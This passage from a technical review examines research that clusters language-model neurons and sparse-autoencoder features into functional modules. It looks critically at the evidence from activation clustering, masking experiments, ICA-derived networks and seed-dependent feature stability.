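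The random groups matched the real ones in size and layer but not in how active their units were. A cluster could therefore be more important than a random group only because its units are more active. Some neurons in a language model are active on most tokens and others on very few, so a fair comparison should match activity too.

### Scoring clusters on the data that made them

Hod and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on images that they had not used to build the activation-based clusters. This matters because a clustering algorithm chooses groups that score well on the data it is given. K-means, for example, reduces the distance between points and their centres, so its groups will look tight on those data even if the data are noise.

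If 1,000 neurons have random, independent activations on 20 prompts, the most correlated of their nearly 500,000 pairs will have a correlation of about 0.8 by chance. On 20 new prompts, that pair's expected correlation is 0. Researchers who select the most similar neurons and report their similarity on the same prompts are therefore partly measuring chance.

Researchers can reduce the risk that the groups reflect chance features of the prompts by forming them on one set of prompts and scoring them on another. If the prompts come from a few hundred templates, or are passages from the same documents, a random split puts near-copies in both sets, so researchers should split by template or document instead. They also have to choose the number of clusters, the threshold and the layer using only the first set. If they try 30 numbers of clusters and keep the one that scores best on the second set,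 they have used that set for fitting too.

A second kind of circularity, which new prompts do not remove, arises when the test measures the same property that was used to form the clusters. If researchers group neurons because they are active on Latin, and then show on fresh prompts that the group is active on Latin, they have shown that the selection is reliable but have learned nothing more about what the neurons do. The visual test of Hod and colleagues comes close to this. They formed the activation-based clusters from units with correlated activations, and then scored them by how well one image could excite all the units together, which is easier if the units are correlated. For VGG on the small photographs, activation-based clusters had Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67 on this test, against 1.46 and 1.00 for clusters based only on weights. Part of this advantage may come from the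 similarity between the clustering criterion and the test.

Disabling a group avoids this overlap when its members were chosen by correlation alone, because correlation does not guarantee that the network will perform worse without the group. The result can then contradict the claim, as it did when Hod and colleagues found that their clusters were important for accuracy but not for particular classes.

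## Clustering raw neuron activations over mixed prompts

Earlier searches for functional groups in language models usually began with a list of functions. Zhang and colleagues, in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), and Xiao and colleagues, in *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024), gave models inputs designed to draw on different abilities, and found that particular neurons were responsible for particular functions. According to Yu and colleagues, the groups that Xiao and colleagues found for different functions overlapped considerably. The model may reuse the same neurons for several functions, or the researchers' list may not match the model's own divisions, so that "translation" and "writing" both draw on some of the same smaller parts.

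Liu and colleagues start from the first possibility and use a method that allows groups to share neurons. Yu and colleagues start from the second and use an algorithm to look for the divisions in mixed prompts.

### Sorting neurons and prompts into matching groups

Yu and colleagues published *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. They used three of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and recorded the activations of the hidden neurons in the feed-forward part of every layer. The 7B model has 18,944 of these neurons in each of its 28 layers, or about 530,000 in all.

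The prompts came from Infinity-Instruct, a large collection of instructions, and fell into seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. Yu and colleagues kept only prompts that clearly belonged to one category and drew 1,200 from each. They used 7,000 of the 8,400 prompts to find modules and set aside the other 1,400 for testing.

Each entry in their matrix is the z-score of a neuron's average absolute activation on one prompt, so +1 means the neuron was one standard deviation more active on that prompt than on the average prompt.

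The algorithm has to put every neuron into one of K modules, and every prompt too. Each module is thus a pair, a set of neurons U and a set of prompts S, which together mark out a block of the matrix. Yu and colleagues score a complete division as the product of two terms:

L = ξ × B

The first term, ξ, is the density: the average entry over all neuron–prompt pairs that fall inside a block. It is high when each module's neurons are unusually active on that module's prompts. The second term, B, is the balance, the harmonic mean of the block sizes:

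B = K / Σ [ 1 / (|U| × |S|) ]

Here |U| and |S| are the numbers of neurons and prompts in a module, and the sum runs over the K modules. Yu and colleagues added this term because maximising density alone tends to produce one huge module and many tiny ones. A harmonic mean depends heavily on its smallest values, so a small module lowers B sharply. If 100 neurons and 100 prompts are each split 50/50 between two modules, each block has 2,500 entries and B is 2,500. If both are split 90/10, the blocks have 8,100 and 100 entries and B falls to about 198. The uneven split would need nearly 13 times the density to score higher.

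The search algorithm, which Yu and colleagues call IterD, improves a division one move at a time:

1. Start from a rough division, such as one from k-means.
2. Keep the prompt groups fixed. Take each neuron in turn, work out L with that neuron in each of the K modules, and move it to the best one.
3. Keep the neuron groups fixed and do the same for each prompt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing moves.

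No move lowers L, so the search eventually stops. Like k-means, it may stop at a division that isn't the best one. The result can depend on the starting division. It can also depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the neurons, because the algorithm makes each move before considering the next neuron.

Yu and colleagues compared IterD with five standard clustering methods at K = 5, 10, 15 and 20, and IterD had the highest L at every K. The results for the 7B model show where its advantage over k-means came from. Balance is in millions, and the last column gives the highest possible balance, the number of neurons times the number of prompts divided by K².

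| K | Density, IterD | Density, k-means | Balance, IterD | Balance, k-means | Highest possible balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.445 | 0.400 | 145.2 | 74.1 | 148.5 |
| 10 | 0.702 | 0.639 | 35.9 | 20.6 | 37.1 |
| 15 | 0.870 | 0.797 | 15.9 | 2.6 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 1.008 | 0.903 | 8.9 | 0.5 | 9.3 |

Most of IterD's advantage over k-means comes from balance. With 20 modules, its density is only 12% higher, but its balance is about 18 times higher. K-means does not try to balance its groups, so this comparison mainly confirms that IterD optimises the score Yu and colleagues wrote for it.

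### How much structure comes from the method

IterD's balance is at least 95% of the maximum at every K, so its modules must be close to equal in size. The algorithm returns K blocks of similar size from any data, including noise. If a model really had one module with 40% of its neurons and another with 2%, the algorithm would tend to split the first and add other neurons to the second.

If all the entries were independent random numbers, the best division of the 7B data into ten modules would have a density of about 0.06, far below the reported 0.70. The neurons' activities are therefore related, but independent noise is the weakest null model to test against.

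Yu and colleagues also present a heatmap for the 7B model with ten modules. Each cell gives the average activation of one module's neurons on prompts from the same module or another. Activation is high on the diagonal, where the neurons and prompts belong to the same module, and low elsewhere. They call this clear visual evidence that the modules are "functionally disentangled". But the heatmap shows the output of an algorithm that chose the groups to make the diagonal high.

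The low values off the diagonal are partly a result of z-scoring. Each neuron's z-scores average zero over all prompts, so a neuron that is above its average on one group of prompts must be below it on average across the other groups. With ten equal groups and an average of +0.70 on the diagonal, the other cells must average about −0.08.

Data without any groups can produce the same picture. Suppose neurons and prompts are spread evenly over the surface of a globe, and a neuron's activation is proportional to the cosine of the angle between its position and the prompt's. Activation is then highest on prompts at the neuron's own position and lowest on those at the opposite point. If the globe is divided into four equal regions around four evenly spaced points, the average activation, after conversion to z-scores, is +0.96 when the neurons and prompts come from the same region and −0.32 when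 they come from different regions. The heatmap has four bright blocks on its diagonal, although no gap separates one region's neurons from the next. A similar construction in nine dimensions with ten regions gives +0.93 on the diagonal and −0.10 everywhere else.

The choice of prompts also makes clean separation more likely. Yu and colleagues discarded prompts that fit more than one category, such as a mathematics problem that asks for a program. Those prompts are the most likely to involve two functions at once, so they would best reveal neurons that serve both mathematics and coding. Clean separation on the remaining prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps the two functions apart in ordinary use.

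### Predicting the category of new prompts

Yu and colleagues' strongest quantitative test uses the 1,400 prompts they set aside. They reduced each prompt to K numbers, the average activation of each module's neurons. They then trained a linear classifier on the first 7,000 prompts to predict the category from those numbers and measured its accuracy on the rest. They had formed the modules without using the category labels or the test prompts. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.14.

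For the 7B model, one of their two classifiers, a linear support vector classifier, gave these accuracies:

| K | IterD | K-means | Best of the five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.629 | 0.560 | 0.571 |
| 10 | 0.775 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| 15 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| 20 | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.804 |

At K = 20, IterD's lead over k-means is 30 prompts out of 1,400. The sampling error of a single accuracy is about one percentage point, so this lead would not mean much on its own. However, IterD came first in all 24 combinations of model, classifier and K. These combinations share test prompts, so they are not independent, but the consistency makes it unlikely that the advantage is an accident of one run.

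IterD produces a better summary of the differences between categories. A classifier can predict a prompt's category from any numbers that vary with that category, whether or not they come from parts with separate functions. Coding and translation prompts differ in vocabulary, punctuation and often language, all of which affect activations. Even averages over 20 random groups of neurons would carry some information about the category, since each is a different weighted sum of the activations. Yu and colleagues do not compare their modules with random groups, so it is unknown how much of the 0.821 depends on the choice of neurons.

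Yu and colleagues also used the K averages to compare categories. Prompts from the same category had similar patterns, and linguistics and translation resembled each other more than most pairs, with a cosine similarity of 0.168 (1 would mean identical patterns and 0 unrelated ones). This comparison shows how the categories relate to each other, but judging whether a module is task-specific would require its average activity on each of the seven categories. Yu and colleagues could calculate those averages from the same data but do not report them.

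### Labels that return as the number of modules changes

Yu and colleagues named each module by giving an advanced language model the prompts that activated it most strongly and asking what those prompts had in common. They did this for the 3B model with 10, 15 and 20 modules. Programming, mathematics and writing appeared each time, which they treat as evidence that the method finds consistent functions.

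However, modules with the same label may not contain the same neurons. The "programming" module at K = 10 and those at K = 20 came from separate runs, and Yu and colleagues do not report how many neurons they share. The mix of prompts could also explain why the labels recur. Coding, mathematics and writing each made up a seventh of the data by design, and the balance term favours groups of roughly that size when K is small. An algorithm that sorted prompts by their most obvious differences would probably find these three groups at every K. Repeating the analysis with code as 2% of the prompts would show how much the programming module depends on the mix.

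The claim that modules form a hierarchy lacks the same measurement. At K = 10, the 3B model has a module labelled "Algorithmic Programming". At K = 20, it has "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming", and modules for creative, formal and professional writing replace the general writing module. Yu and colleagues describe this as large modules splitting into specialised ones. IterD does not require small groups to lie inside larger ones, so nesting would be a real finding if it occurred. To establish it, they would need to show that most neurons in the two programming modules at K = 20 also belong to the single programming module at K = 10.

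The labels at K = 5 raise a different doubt. The appendix to the study prints the naming model's full response for five modules, and three of its five descriptions concern the form or language of the prompt:

| Description of the module's top prompts | What the prompts share |
|---|---|
| Instructions that assign the model a role or a detailed task | Form |
| Short, direct queries | Form |
| Prompts in languages other than English | Language |
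| Creative writing, especially stories and screenplays | Task |
| Problems from programming competitions | Task |

The non-English prompts include question answering, translation and text completion. A module that is more active on these prompts may well be real, but it is not specific to a task in the sense of the seven categories.

The module for short queries could arise from the averaging alone. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the first token of every prompt and 1 on each later token. Its average is 1.9 on a prompt of 10 tokens and 1.09 on a prompt of 100. All such neurons would have higher averages on short prompts, and the algorithm would group them, although they respond to the start of any text. Matching prompts for length, or leaving out the first few tokens, would test this explanation.

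Yu and colleagues also report that different modules have their neurons concentrated in different layers. In the 3B model with ten modules, the module for information retrieval and direct queries is concentrated in layers 1 and 2, "Algorithmic Programming" peaks at layer 23, and role-playing peaks at layer 26. Mathematics and physics have two peaks, at layers 15 and 32. One non-English module has many neurons in the early and late layers and few in the middle. Yu and colleagues connect this pattern with an existing proposal that models convert other languages into an English-centred form and then back.

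The algorithm had no information about layers, so its objective did not directly produce these concentrations. They are still weaker evidence than they seem, because neurons in the same layer receive the same input and often respond alike, so almost any clustering of activations would show some concentration by layer. Counting neurons also does not establish Yu and colleagues' claim that retrieval "requires only lower-layer processing". To show that, they would have to disable the neurons in later layers and find that retrieval still worked.

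They also draw the neurons on a two-dimensional map, where the groups for programming, mathematics and science lie close together and those for linguistics and translation often lie where other groups meet. Neurons have no natural position on such a map, so closeness presumably reflects similar activation, which the clustering also used.

Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a measure of agreement between repeated runs, a comparison with a null model, or an ablation. The study therefore does not show whether a new starting division or new prompts would group the same neurons together, or whether removing those neurons would impair any function. Strong activation is generally a poor guide to how much a neuron affects the output. By the definitions used here, Yu and colleagues have found candidate modules whose average activity differs between kinds of prompt.

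### Networks that can share neurons

Liu and colleagues tested recurrence more directly. They studied GPT-2 and two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base. They call each MLP output a neuron, so GPT-2 has 9,216 neurons and ChatGLM3 has 114,688.

They recorded each neuron's activation at every token instead of averaging over tokens, so a 300-token text gave each neuron a series of 300 numbers. They treated these series like the readings a brain scanner takes over time at each point in the brain, and used independent component analysis (ICA) to break them down into ten hidden signals. Each signal gave one functional network.

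They first ran this analysis on pooled texts, 100 each from news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code, and used the ten resulting networks as templates. They then analysed 100 new texts from each source, one text at a time, and counted the networks that matched a template. A network matched if its intersection over union with a template (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either network) was above 0.2.

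When texts from different sources are pooled, neurons may vary together only because they respond to differences between the sources, such as news and code. Analysing single texts avoids this problem, since a single news article contains no such contrast. If a template found in the pooled texts also appears in single articles, differences between sources cannot fully explain it.

The threshold of 0.2 is lenient, since two networks of 30 neurons reach it by sharing only 10. Liu and colleagues chose it because networks above it looked reasonably similar to the eye, and because of their experience with brain data. Even so, two random sets of 30 from GPT-2's 9,216 neurons would have an expected overlap below 0.002, so chance would rarely produce a match.

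A more plausible explanation than chance is that the same few neurons enter nearly every network, whatever the text, because their outputs are very large. Liu and colleagues do not describe putting individual neurons on a common scale, and reducing thousands of series to ten signals gives the most weight to the neurons that vary most.

The number of matches fell steeply as the models grew. The 400 single texts could give up to 4,000 networks for each model. Across the ten templates, GPT-2 had 2,716 matches, Qwen2.5 had 648 and ChatGLM3 had 19. A single text can count more than once in these totals. In GPT-2, for example, 100 encyclopedia articles contained 208 networks that matched the first template, so some articles must have contained several.

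Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components from a short text cannot recover the networks in the templates. They do not conclude that larger models have fewer recurring networks. Experiments with longer texts and more components could test this explanation. For now, the evidence for recurring networks is good for GPT-2, mixed for Qwen2.5 and almost absent for ChatGLM3.

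In Qwen2.5, the matches also differ by source. Five templates account for nearly all of them:

| Template | News | Encyclopedia | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64 | 73 | 55 | 58 |
| 10 | 64 | 70 | 55 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 59 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 |

Template 7 recurs in every kind of text, so its membership is fairly stable. Templates 2 and 8 recur almost only in code, which makes them the study's best candidates for networks that are both stable and specialised. But a network's neurons may still be active in news even if ICA doesn't find the network there, because ten stronger signals may have taken up all the components. Liu and colleagues could have settled this by measuring the activity of each template's neurons directly on every source.

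### Removing, keeping and amplifying networks

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the networks matter to performance. They fine-tuned GPT-2 separately for each of eight language tasks. For each task, they compared masking the neurons in ten functional networks, less than 2% of all neurons, with masking a random 15%. The scores below are accuracies, except for question answering, which uses F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer).

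| Task | No masking | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.681 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 0.340 | 0.315 | 0.134 |

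The networks clearly contain neurons that GPT-2 depends on. Masking them reduced a strong classifier of film reviews to barely above chance, while masking at least seven times as many randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

Masking one network at a time on AG News lowered accuracy substantially for only some networks, and the drop did not depend simply on the number of neurons removed. Removing one network of 36 neurons reduced accuracy from 0.861 to 0.575, nearly as much as removing all ten networks. Removing one network of 15 neurons reduced it to 0.675, but removing another of the same size reduced it only to 0.848, and removing the largest, with 72 neurons, only to 0.847.

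Liu and colleagues did not match the random neurons in their comparison for output size, and the comparison by Hod and colleagues has the same gap. If the functional networks contain the few neurons with the largest outputs, masking random neurons with equally large outputs might do as much damage.

Masking was far more destructive in the two larger models. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 0.844 to 0 on film reviews and from 0.719 to 0 on news topics. A model that had lost only the ability to classify sentiment would still get about half the reviews right by chance, so a score of zero suggests that Qwen2.5 no longer gave usable answers.

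Liu and colleagues' examples from ChatGLM3 support this reading. They asked the model to summarise a news article while masking one network at a time. It just repeated the same number when they masked one network of 2,925 neurons, but it still produced a mostly readable summary when they masked another of 4,016. The summary was fluent when they masked a random 15% of the model's neurons. Some of these networks are therefore essential for producing coherent text, which every task in the study requires.

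Damage of this kind is weak evidence of specialisation, because masking a task-specific network would leave other tasks intact. Liu and colleagues reported the loss task by task, without a table showing how masking each network affects every task. None of the tasks involved writing code or solving mathematics problems, so they did not test whether the two networks that recur in code are needed for code.

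They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the neurons in the functional networks and masking the rest. With ten networks, or 58 neurons, GPT-2's accuracy on film reviews was 0.520. They then raised the number of ICA components in steps to 512, which kept 1,357 neurons (about 15% of the total) and returned accuracy to the original 0.916. They conclude that roughly a tenth of a model's neurons is enough for acceptable performance. However, masking MLP outputs leaves the attention heads working, so the remaining neurons do not produce this performance alone.

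Keeping more neurons did not always raise accuracy. When Liu and colleagues went from 10 to 64 networks in Qwen2.5, they kept 7,423 neurons instead of 1,876, but accuracy on news topics fell from 0.120 to 0.006. With 128 networks, accuracy rose to 0.728. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that each network adds a separate share of the ability.

Some of the recovered scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatically acceptable, Qwen2.5 and ChatGLM3 both scored exactly 0.6913 with 64, 128, 256 and 512 networks. A model gets that score by calling every sentence acceptable, so it can recover the score without any knowledge of grammar, as long as it produces valid answers.

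In a January 2026 revision, Liu and colleagues add that amplifying the neurons in a network can improve the model's performance, either overall or on specific tasks. If amplifying a network helps one task and leaves the others unchanged, that is evidence of a task-specific role. A general improvement suggests that the network is useful for many tasks, or that the model's outputs were already poorly scaled. Amplification also complements masking, because masking can break a model in ways that hide what a network contributes.

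### Comparing network activity between models

*FNF*, from the same research group, uses functional networks to test whether one model derives from another. It runs both models on ten passages from WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles, and extracts 64 networks from each model with a version of ICA. For each network, it averages the member neurons' activations at each token to get a curve of the network's activity through the passage. It then computes the rank correlation between every curve from one model and every curve from the other, averages each pair's correlation over the ten passages, and reports the highest of the 4,096 averages.

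Models with a common origin generally score much higher than unrelated ones:

| Models compared | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | Fine-tuned | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma, a mathematics model | Both from LLaMA2, the second trained on 700 billion further tokens | 0.83 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna | Both from LLaMA2 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 3B | Same family, different sizes | 0.54 |
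| Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B | Same family, different sizes | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and LLaMA3-8B | Unrelated | 0.38 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.30 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.21 |

The researchers regard a correlation above 0.5 as strong. By that standard, at least one network keeps much of its pattern of activity through extensive further training. The pattern also persists after heavy pruning. With half of a model's parameters removed, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.97, depending on the model and the pruning method.

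The score measures whether similar activity recurs, which is a looser requirement than whether the same neurons are grouped together again. It does not compare lists of neurons, and shuffling the order of a model's neurons barely changes it. That is useful for detecting copied models, but the score can be high even when the neurons in the network have changed considerably. It also describes only the best-matching pair, so the other 63 networks in each model could differ completely.

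We also can't infer from this consistency what task a network serves. All ten passages come from the same kind of text, and a network that follows sentence boundaries or position in the passage would match well between related models while taking part in every task. Llemma's high score means that at least one pattern of activity on encyclopedia text survived a great deal of training in mathematics, but it isn't evidence of whether the same network helps with mathematics.

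The low scores for unrelated models are more informative about function. If the networks corresponded to functions that every competent language model needs, separately trained models should share at least one or two closely matching patterns. But the best match out of 4,096 reached only 0.21 to 0.38 in the three unrelated pairs above. Averaging the activations of neurons with opposite signs could hide some real matches. Otherwise, the result suggests that these networks depend heavily on how a particular model was trained, and that a separately trained model may not divide functions in the same way.

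## Clustering learned features that are active together

One neuron may take part in several unrelated computations. A partition assigns each neuron to a single group, so if a neuron is active on both Korean text and legal citations, its group will mix the two. To avoid this, some researchers cluster the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons.

An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on a language model's activations at one point in the model, such as the output of layer 12. Its encoder converts a token's list of numbers, x, into a much longer list of feature activations, almost all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x from the few active features:

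x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction (a fixed list of numbers as long as x), and b is a constant. Each direction can involve many neurons, and different directions can share neurons. If training goes well, "Korean" and "legal citation" become separate features, which clustering can place in different groups.

### Groups from a broad collection of text

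*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), an early study of this kind, used Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and a layer-12 SAE with about 16,000 features. On average, 41 of these features are active per token.

Li and colleagues ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a mixed collection that includes code, scientific papers and chat. They split up to 1,024 tokens from each document into blocks of 256 and recorded which features fired in each block. Two features count as co-occurring if both fire in the same block, even 200 tokens apart.

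The main measure of co-occurrence was the phi coefficient:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a × a′ × b × b′)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, m₀₀ is the number in which neither fires, m₁₀ is the number in which only the first fires, and m₀₁ is the number in which only the second fires. The first feature fires in a blocks and doesn't fire in a′ blocks, and b and b′ are the same counts for the second. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros. The following table compares phi with two simpler measures for invented features in 1,000 blocks.

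| Pair | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Phi | Simple matching | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 | 40 | 860 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| A and D | 90 | 10 | 810 | 90 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

For A and B, phi is (60 × 860 − 40 × 40) / 90,000, or 0.56. A and C co-occur at exactly the chance rate, but their simple matching score, the share of blocks in which the two features agree, is 0.82 because both are usually inactive. A and D also co-occur at the chance rate, but their overlap coefficient, the number of co-occurrences divided by the count of the rarer feature, is 0.90 because D is active in almost every block.

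Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering. This method treats the similarities as links in a graph, gives each feature a few coordinates so that strongly linked features lie close together, and uses those coordinates to sort the features into a number of groups the researcher chooses. With two groups, roughly half the features fell into a group for code and mathematics and the rest into a group for English text. With three, the English group split into one more active on dialogue and short messages and one more active on scientific papers.

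The researchers identified these specialities by running the model on 10,000 documents and counting, for each type of document, how often each group had the highest share of its features active. The clustering didn't use the document types, so this is reasonable evidence that the groups correspond to types of text. But a group with thousands of features that covers all code and mathematics is far broader than a task-specific module. The count also records only which group ranked first, so it doesn't show how active the code group is on ordinary prose.

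In their main statistical test, Li and colleagues asked whether features that fire together also have similar directions, against the null hypothesis that co-occurring features are spread uniformly through the space of directions. They first clustered the features again, this time by the similarity of their directions, and measured how well the two clusterings agreed. Agreement was 954 standard deviations above its level with shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction and tested it on the 20% of features they had held back. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its level with random directions.

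These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. With 16,000 features, even modest agreement is very far from what shuffling produces. Features that varied gradually from code to conversation, without forming separate groups, would also pass the test.

Li and colleagues compared five measures of co-occurrence. Phi gives the closest match between co-occurrence groups and geometry, while the code and mathematics group appears with all five measures. This is a useful check on the method, but all five clusterings used the same SAE and the same mix of documents. As with neurons, two features can be grouped together just because both are more active on code, even if they are unrelated within code.

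Clustering over a corpus can also give much smaller groups. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) links features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one feature fired reduces uncertainty about whether the other did. It keeps the top 1% of pairs, applies community detection, and discards groups of fewer than four features, leaving 814 clusters. The difference between three groups and 814 comes largely from the settings, so neither number is a count of the model's modules.

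### Groups from a handful of prompts

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built groups of features from single prompts rather than from statistics collected over a corpus, then tested what the groups do. The study appeared in the proceedings of the ACL conference in July 2026.

Their questions each combine a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city". One set covered the capital, currency and language of 10 countries. A second asked for 11 English words in Spanish, French or German, and a third applied five transformations, such as past tense or antonym, to eight verbs. A typical prompt stated three other countries' capitals and ended with "The capital city of China is". For each prompt, they built groups, which they call components, in four steps:

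1. At every layer of Gemma 2 2B, select the five most active SAE features at each token.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlate above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens.
3. Remove features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, and any feature left without links.
4. Treat each set of features that the remaining links join together as one component.

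A correlation above 0.9 is easier to reach on a short prompt, and a prompt like this has only about 30 tokens. If two features fire on the word "China" and nowhere else in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1. A component may therefore contain little more than features that respond to the same word at successive layers.

Deng and colleagues call a component context-consistent if it recurs when the other half of the question changes. The main China components from the capital and currency prompts were identical, and the "language" components from the China and Nigeria prompts differed by only a few links. These examples are encouraging, but the study gives no overall agreement score. For countries and translation, they then defined each concept's component as the features common to all its relations, and each relation's component as the features common to all its concepts, so the final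 components recur across these prompts by construction. For verbs, they used a separate component for each combination of concept and relation because this steered the model better.

Removing components changed the model's answers in understandable ways. When asked for China's capital, the model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China component, its top answers were "Madrid", "Warsaw" and "Rome". Without the "capital" component, its top answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing", and the probability of "Beijing" fell to about 6%.

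The researchers also removed one component while amplifying another, using prompts worded differently from those used to find the components. When they removed the China component and amplified the Nigeria component, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". When they also replaced the "currency" component with the "capital" component, the model answered a question about China's currency with "Abuja". The table shows how often the model's answer matched the amplified components.

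| Part of the question replaced | Countries | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Steering towards synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never worked when the verb stayed the same. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may represent such relations better.

For countries, the single most influential feature in each component succeeded on its own in 83% of cases for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both. The component's other features add to the effect, but less, so a high success rate is not by itself evidence that the features work as a module.

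The team also checked whether removing a component harmed the model's answers to other questions, all of which the intact model had answered correctly. In this check, accuracy on the component's own task excludes questions that overlap with the component.

| Components removed | Accuracy on countries | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 100% | 93% | 100% |
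| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country components are quite specific by this test, but intervening on the verb components damages translation about as much as it damages other verb questions. The model also uses the China component for questions about capitals, currencies and languages, so the component is better described as a recurring group of features for a concept than as a task-specific module.

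Two choices make the components look more specific than the model as a whole may be. First, step 3 discards frequently active features, which excludes the machinery that many tasks share. In preliminary experiments, removing these features made the output incoherent. Second, the researchers chose or combined components by hand, partly by checking which ones changed the answers in the expected way. They could not rely on automatic descriptions of the features, since none of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

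Li and colleagues clustered features over a corpus, so they could see how groups behave across many kinds of text, but a group for one country would go unnoticed among thousands of other features. Building groups from single prompts let Deng and colleagues isolate such a group and show that it affects answers, though their three sets of short questions can't show what else it does in ordinary text.

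### Features that change with the random seed

Clustering features adds a source of instability that clustering neurons doesn't. The neurons in a fixed model are the same each time researchers repeat the analysis, but a second SAE trained on that model may not learn the same features as the first.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that set their initial weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both procedures gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The share of features that met this test was 42% for Pythia 160M, a small open model,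 and 30% for Llama 3 8B.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier given a more favorable result, reporting that SAE training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute much of the difference to SAE size and design. Larger SAEs share fewer features, and so do those that use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each token. Two later studies fit the pattern for size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tested SAEs with only 15 features, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared three sizes.

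| Study | Features in each SAE | Share matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% |

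The studies used different models and matching rules, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Two SAEs can both reconstruct activations accurately without learning the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one Gemma-2-2B setting, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the full-data level at 5 million.

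The largest study of seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), had more favourable results. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if any feature there had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The stable features mattered much more for reconstruction and prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because those fire rarely. Unstable features more often responded to surface details such as word fragments.

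Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a feature will recur.

Li's and Deng's studies did not test for this problem. Both used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had initialised every SAE from the same seed. The shared seed could especially affect the links that Deng and colleagues drew between layers, because it may make features in neighbouring layers more alike.

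### Whether groups could recur when features do not

A group of features could recur as a whole even if none of its members did. Suppose one SAE represents a plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets cover the whole plane, but the highest cosine similarity between their directions is 0.5, so no features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

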